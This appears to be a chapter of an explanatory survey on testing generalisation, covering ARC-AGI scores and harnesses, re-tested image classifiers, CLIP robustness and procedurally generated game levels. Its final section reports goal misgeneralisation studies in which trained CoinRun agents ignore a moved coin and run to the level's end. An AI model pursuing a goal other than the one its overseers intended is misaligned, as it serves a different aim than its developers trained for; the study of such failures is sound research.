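ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format but requires more steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the older ones. In May 2025 the best general-purpose models scored about 3%. The winners of that year's contest, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, scored 24% on the private set with a small model trained on artificial puzzles. ARC Prize puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle.

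Around the same time, developers began to add checking procedures to models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from Poetiq that has GPT-5.2 write code for each puzzle, then runs the code, checks it and corrects the errors. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% without such procedures, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, reports 95% for GPT-6 Astra. In the contest, four teams had passed 85% on the private set by December, and the best reached 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

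### ARC-AGI-3: scoring exploration

The third version, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the demonstrations with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine what the player has learned. *Schema* (2026), which presents a system for learning such games, counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

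The designers checked novelty with a practical measure related to Chollet's shortest program. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also let players that moved at random make up to a million moves, to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

Scores depend on the number of actions, which makes the third version closer to Chollet's definition than the others. For each completed level,

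level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

An agent that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%. The score for a game is a weighted average in which later levels count for more. If level 1 has weight 1, level 2 weight 2 and so on, the weights of a six-level game add up to 21. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions gets

(1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 21 = 7.1%

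although it has passed half the levels. Low scores on this benchmark therefore don't mean that a model solved almost no levels. The formula also counts only actions that affect the game. Reasoning between moves is free, as is everything that the model learned before the game began.

The human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and no level could score above 100%. In April 2026 the Foundation switched to the median of the people who finished the level and raised the cap to 115%. Under the new rules, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%.

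The average person also scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the Foundation's game logs to estimate that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is at least based on records of play.

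The table shows how quickly scores on the semi-private games rose. All of these models ran in the Foundation's own basic harness.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (revised rule) |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
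| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The December figures come from Faisal, who reported them two days after the Foundation's announcement.

### One model, two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with what ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

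The harnesses differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's researchers, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, had investigated in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, this time letting the model keep its reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

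Chollet accepted settings of this kind. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he describes general settings that every customer can use as fair, and distinguishes them from harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The need for such a rule was already clear at the launch. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% mostly reflected the builders' understanding of the game.

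ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. These are four of them, with the cost of the whole run to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
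| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. In the Standard harness, low effort is worse than none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model without private reasoning may put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which survive from one move to the next.

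TNW's title is an exaggeration, however. A comparison between models is fair only if the harness stays the same. In the Standard harness, the semi-private score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With retained reasoning, the score went from 38.3% to 99.9%, though here the older model played the public games and OpenAI ran the test itself. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons. Several outlets, including TNW, compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which is misleading because part of that difference comes from the new harness.

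So every ARC-AGI-3 score measures a model together with its harness, and the right harness depends on the question. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should cope with them. But the human testers did not forget their thoughts after each move, so a comparison with people seems fairer with the adapter. The harness still matters for newer models. In December, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

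### Better at novelty, or better prepared?

In April 2026 Chollet said that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise came within months, and how the models play supports his view. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many as the baseline on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. Astra's notes also contained compact rules for how each game worked, written in a shorthand it had made up, which is hard to reconcile with blind trial and error.

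Higher spending on computing alone doesn't explain the improvement either. GPT-5.5's run cost about $10,000 and scored 0.43%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Astra's best Standard run cost 2.6 times as much and scored about 146 times as high. Astra was still expensive compared with people. Its 99.9% score cost an average of about $342 a game across 55 games, whereas a human tester received about $13 for each attempt and $5 more for each success.

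Cost is weaker evidence of generalisation on the older puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost by a factor of more than a thousand. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. A low cost can mean that a system learns new rules quickly, or that its builders did much of the work beforehand.

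There is direct evidence of preparation for the first two versions. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as a strong sign that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent and solve puzzles, checking the answers automatically and training on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The hidden puzzles would still be new, but each would closely resemble puzzles in the training data. In Chollet's terms, the benchmark would then test local rather than broad generalisation. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, by design or by accident.

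Small specialised systems show how far preparation can go. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company's researchers designed around the grids and trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after about four hours on a single processor, but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A high score on the first version therefore does not require general ability. Yet the network has seen far less data than any large language model, so by Chollet's formula it might count as the more efficient learner, if one ignores the knowledge its designers built into it.

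The evidence of preparation for ARC-AGI-3 is more circumstantial. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public, and the model scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8, which had reached 1.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor and was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to better logical reasoning.

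Both explanations are probably partly right. The hidden games are new, so a model that learns them in fewer moves than most people is doing more than recalling answers. But they have the same format as the public games, so success on them cannot show how much of the ability would carry over to a different format. Tests like Witness can show this, but one test by one author is weak evidence that the gains on ARC-AGI-3 overstate the wider improvement.

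It is also unclear which ability the games require. The designers made them turn-based so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning rather than perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, here the ability to turn a grid of numbers into a spatial picture, still governs the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the broader objection that benchmarks of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize concedes that its games, unlike most real-world situations, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas.

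## New photographs for old labels: re-testing image classifiers

Each ARC-AGI puzzle has a new rule. A simpler test of generalisation keeps the task the same and changes only the pictures. Researchers ran such tests on image classifiers between 2018 and 2024. The networks they tested are now obsolete, but the test sets and calculations are still used.

### Repeating the recipe

By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning networks against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The rising scores could have reflected real progress or a growing fit to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets using the original procedures. An earlier version, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had covered only CIFAR-10.

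For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the originals came from. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. They paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object from grids of 48 candidates, with instructions close to the original ones. The resulting 10,000 photographs are called ImageNetV2. The table shows how some existing networks did on the old and new pictures.

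| Test | Network | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop (points) | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
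| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Every network did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network had the right label among its top five guesses for 96% of the original pictures and 90% of the new ones. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest had scored 89% on that measure, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

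Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of overusing the old test + effect of different pictures + sampling error

Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, because the margin of error for 10,000 pictures is at most 1 point either way. If overuse were the main cause, later networks should have lost some of their advantage on the new pictures, since researchers had had more time to tune them to the old ones. The fitted lines show the opposite:

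CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the old pictures came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones, and the networks' ranking hardly changed. The researchers therefore thought overuse of the old pictures was an unlikely explanation for the lower scores on the new ones, though they could not rule out a form of it that affects every network about equally.

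The researchers suspected that the choice of pictures had lowered the networks' accuracy, so they tested sets selected in different ways. On average, 71% of the workers who saw an original ImageNet picture agreed that it showed the labelled object. The figure for ImageNetV2 was similar, at 73%, but the networks' accuracy was on average 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test set. On a second set, which excluded pictures with less than 70% agreement, accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. On a third set, made up of the ten pictures per class that workers had selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

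The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how the testers choose among correctly labelled pictures, so the 12-point drop for ImageNet classifiers doesn't apply to new photographs in general. The new pictures don't seem to be harder for people, though. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new pictures that were hardest for the networks.

### Damaging the old pictures

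ImageNetV2 can't show which property of the new photographs causes the errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, kept the original ImageNet pictures and damaged them in known ways. Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which all add random specks
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
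- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every picture. Some types are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The corruption error for type c is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

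where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7%, meaning that on damaged pictures it makes on average 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet. On undamaged pictures it makes 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so its relative advantage is smaller when the pictures are damaged.

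A network can have a low mCE just because it is better at recognising objects. Suppose fog raises a network's error rate from 24% to 60%, and AlexNet's from 44% to 80%. The corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, which looks like an improvement, but fog raised both error rates by 36 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged pictures. In this example it gives 36/36 = 100%. By that measure, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

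### Accuracy on the line

The pattern Recht and colleagues found is much more general. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 trained models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test pictures against its accuracy on shifted ones. The points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The R² of the fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.997 for another CIFAR-10 replica, and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training pictures moved it along the line but not off it. Much older methods followed the same line as neural networks.

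These fits use transformed accuracies, because a straight line can't hold over the whole range from 0% to 100%. For a network that scores 40% on the old CIFAR-10 pictures, the formula above predicts −5.1% on the new ones. Miller and colleagues therefore plotted the *probit* of each accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit of 50% is 0, and the scale stretches without limit towards 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%.

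Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this produces a line. As in an item response model, each network has a skill s and each picture a difficulty τ, and here the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy on the whole set satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

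The right-hand side is linear in s. This is true for both test sets, each with its own μ and σ, so the two transformed accuracies are also linear functions of each other. Recht and colleagues present this only as an illustration. It assumes that the shift changes how hard the pictures are, but that each network has the same level of skill for all of the pictures.

### Where the line fails

Under some shifts, plotting networks' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the old doesn't produce a line. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another, where staining and imaging differed. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new one, so for this task, accuracy on an ordinary test barely predicts accuracy elsewhere.

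The line also fitted poorly for CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added, with an R² of 0.44. The fit rose to 0.93 when the researchers matched the noise to the statistical structure of the pictures, in which neighbouring points tend to vary together. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that had not.

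Choosing test pictures selectively can also bend the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the new one. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori, Dave and colleagues found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) that networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger networks each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that the networks that do best on ordinary tests do worst under a shift.

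Checking whether networks' accuracies on the original and shifted pictures follow a line normally requires correct labels for the shifted ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial workaround. When the accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer tend to follow a similar one, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

### Effective robustness, with an example

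When a line exists, it can serve as a baseline. Suppose network A scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, and network B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted pictures but loses 14 points to A's 5. Taori and colleagues separate the two effects by defining *effective robustness* as

ρ = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(accuracy on ordinary pictures)

where β is the accuracy that the line predicts. On a graph, ρ is the network's height above the line.

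OpenAI's CLIP makes a good example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the web together with the text that accompanied them. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the best match from a list of descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", so it can take the ImageNet test without having trained on ImageNet labels. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. With the line from Recht and colleagues,

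β = 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4

ρ = 70.1 − 64.4 = +5.7 points

CLIP scored 70.1% on the new photographs, 5.7 points above the 64.4% expected of an ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet score.

The scale matters more for networks with higher scores. Radford and colleagues also adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier on top of it with the ImageNet training labels. The last column of the table uses a rough probit line through just two networks from the first table, AlexNet and ResNet-152.

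| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ, plain line | ρ, probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 76.2% | 70.1% | +5.7 | +5.5 |
| Adapted to ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | +1.3 | +0.1 |

The two lines nearly agree at 76% but differ by more than a point at 85%, which is higher than the accuracy of any network Recht and colleagues used for their fit. Small values of ρ therefore mean little for very accurate networks.

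A high ρ isn't always useful, because a change to a network can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues found this with networks trained to resist deliberately misleading pictures. On one test with neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points but were 8.5 points less accurate than the same networks without the special training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in accuracy, which they call *relative robustness*.

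### What lifted CLIP above the line

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, 86 of them designed or trained specially for robustness, and found that hardly anything moved networks off the ImageNetV2 line. Effective robustness on artificially corrupted pictures correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2's new photographs. The largest gains, about 2 points at most, came from networks trained on much more data, but one network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23.

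Radford and colleagues found that CLIP went much further, with versions of it closing up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted pictures across seven shifted sets. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted sets, and most of the extra robustness disappeared. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that further training on ImageNet reduced robustness, but that a significant part of it remained.

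CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both stayed near the same line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy under changed conditions, so learning from language had not made the network more robust.

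Fang and colleagues also did the reverse, training a network on 15 million varied Flickr pictures with almost no use of language. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two had about the same effective robustness. The wording of the descriptions and CLIP's training objective also made little difference, and earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures as the cause. The researchers concluded that CLIP was robust because its training pictures were more diverse.

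### Does web data leave anything out?

Diverse training pictures could help a network by teaching it more general features, or simply by including the kinds of picture that were meant to be unfamiliar in the test. In the second case, the network would score above the line, but this would not show that it generalises any better.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched a large web collection for pictures that closely resembled the test pictures and removed them. A CLIP model trained on the rest still did well. But in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) pointed out that removing copies of a sketch leaves thousands of other sketches behind. They built a program to tell photographs from *renditions*, such as drawings and paintings, and estimated that renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web collection, or about 16 million pictures,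 and still made up at least 6.4% of the filtered collection from 2023. The lower bound for ImageNet was 0.4%.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the program had classed as photographs. This model did much worse on renditions than ordinary CLIP, and they concluded that training on web data only appears to make models generalise to new styles. This is strong evidence about drawings and paintings, but it doesn't explain CLIP's lead on ImageNetV2, which consists of photographs. The general benefit of diverse data remains a plausible explanation for that lead.

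The same problem affects ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, a large public collection of web pictures. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar pictures. The team designed six stranger distortions, which include rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, covering it with stickers or geometric shapes, and cutting it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to pictures from 16 broad classes. They tested 58 vision models on the distorted pictures, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample.

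Most models did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues treat this as one sign that LAION-C's distortions are new to the models, but low scores can also mean that the damage has removed the information needed to recognise the object. They also give more direct evidence. By a standard measure of the distance between sets of pictures, LAION-C is about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C is only about 40 units from it.

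They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, and the best models matched or beat the best person. If the training data contains none of the distortions, this counts against the view that models succeed on shifted pictures only because they were trained on similar ones. It doesn't show that the models see as people do in general, because the test covers only six artificial distortions and a short viewing time.

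### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Current systems often answer questions about pictures instead of choosing a label, but researchers still use the older test sets for some of this work. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A to check whether a method can still detect a model's mistakes when the pictures change. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), most benchmarks for vision-language models still consist of everyday photographs and generic questions, so high scores on them may not carry over to medical images, charts or screenshots. These benchmarks also rarely test whether rewording a question makes a model fail, a problem that classifiers with fixed labels do not have.

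In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), Saxena and colleagues apply the ImageNet-C approach to several current model families, using many distortions at different severities. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) accepts such tests as evidence that performance can be fragile when the input changes, but notes that VLM-RobustBench covers a limited set of benchmarks. It also argues that damaged pictures mainly test perception. A model might read a blurred chart correctly and still go wrong because of a clear but irrelevant object, so the paper adds meaningful distractions of this kind to test reasoning as well.

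## Generated game levels: how many environments an agent must see

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* acts in an environment, often a video game, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Image classifiers had separate training and test pictures from the start, but Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers customarily tested agents in the same environments used for training.

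### A skill or a memorised route

The standard test was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. The games are very different from one another, but within each game an agent keeps meeting nearly the same situations, so it can score well by memorising which button to press at each point.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) showed how misleading such scores can be. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in the Atari games. An agent moved to the next level if it completed the current one and went back to the first if it failed. In most of the games tested, agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

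The custom lasted partly because levels were scarce. An earlier benchmark divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, but there were so few training levels that agents struggled to generalise at all. A level generator, a program that builds a level from a number called a seed, removes this limit. Researchers can make training and test sets of any size by using different seeds.

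### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun for this purpose. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, so nearly every attempt it made was on a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps and then played new levels from the same generator.

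The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repeats. The smaller network has three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the picture. The larger one, IMPALA-CNN, has more layers.

| Training levels | Smaller: training | Smaller: new | Gap | Larger: training | Larger: new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
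| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded scores.)

The agent with an unlimited supply of levels saw about 2 million during training. At that rate, an agent with only 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, often enough to memorise it. Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new ones.

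The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on its network. With 100 training levels, the smaller and larger network designs do equally well on new levels. But to solve about 84% of new levels, the smaller network needs 8,000 training levels and the larger one needs only 1,000.

Judged by the gap alone, the smaller network would look better than it is. Between 100 and 16,000 training levels, its gap shrinks by 31 points, but its score on new levels rises by only 21. The rest of the reduction comes from a fall in its training score.

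Other games require different numbers of levels. In a maze game where agents saw only nearby cells, those trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of the training mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes. These agents used the larger network with an added memory component, so the game is not the only difference from CoinRun. Still, the mazes look much simpler than CoinRun's levels, so a game's appearance is a poor guide to how many levels an agent needs.

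### Regularisation and random actions

*Regularisation* means any change to training that discourages a network from fitting its training cases too closely. It was common for image classifiers but rare in reinforcement learning, where it had no visible benefit as long as researchers tested agents on their training levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried several forms on agents with 500 CoinRun levels:

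- a penalty on large parameter values
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- covering random rectangles of the picture with random colours
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network

All four methods improved results on new levels, though dropout helped less than the penalty. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than the best one alone, perhaps because they all address the same weakness.

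Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these. In one version, the researchers sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. This probably helped because an agent that keeps getting pushed off its route can't rely on memorising it. The method may not work everywhere, since an earlier study of mazes found that similar methods often failed to prevent memorisation.

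### Sixteen games instead of one

Results from a single game might reflect a peculiarity of that game. Cobbe and colleagues therefore released Procgen in 2019, a set of sixteen games with generated levels, including CoinRun. The games have the same controls and picture size, so researchers can use one training program for all of them.

Agents trained on few levels again did much worse on new levels in almost every game, and closing the gap took up to 10,000 training levels. Larger networks generalised better, while the small network from the first CoinRun experiments almost completely failed to learn. In some games the gap was small only because agents did badly on both training and test levels.

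To compare methods across all the games, the researchers rescale each game's score before averaging:

normalised score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are approximate limits chosen for each game. The paper recommends 500 training levels, about the number at which agents begin to generalise.

Developers can still tune their methods to the sixteen public games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a contest whose organisers created four extra games to evaluate the entries.

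Procgen's standard test covers only one kind of generalisation. Each agent trains on a single game and is tested on levels from the same generator, so anything the generator never varies is the same in training and testing.

### The moved coin

CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, many more than the agents needed to perform as well on new levels as on training levels. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the right end, but they generally ignored the coin.

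Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to reinforce. They distinguish it from a *capability failure*, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But in training, "go right" and "get the coin" always led to the same place, so both goals earned the same reward. A single demonstration of an ARC puzzle can similarly fit several rules.

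Another test supported the idea that the agents had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. In a separate maze game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice was wrong only if the researchers had wanted it to find lines.

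### Why one score is not enough

Suppose two agents each get the coin in 60% of levels after it has moved. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| gets the coin | 60% | 60% |
| dies or gets stuck | 38% | 2% |
| reaches the end without the coin | 2% | 38% |

Agent A needs to avoid obstacles better. Agent B plays almost perfectly but has the wrong goal, and more practice on the old levels would not help it. Both get the same coin score, so distinguishing them requires also measuring how often the agent reaches the end without the coin. Langosco and colleagues counted these cases separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck.

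An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. *CoinRun* (2023) shows how much the baseline matters. Its trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking out the coin.

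Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

P(τ | agent) = Σ over goals R of P(τ | R) · P(R)

P(τ | device) = Σ over fixed rules d of P(τ | d) · P(d)

The test compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour. The first is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the second is that it is mechanically following a rule for what to do in each situation. If the reward is low but the goal explanation has the higher probability on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a simple 20 × 20 grid world, the test correctly classified paths to the goal's old position as goal-directed and mostly random paths as not goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so counting outcomes is more useful there.

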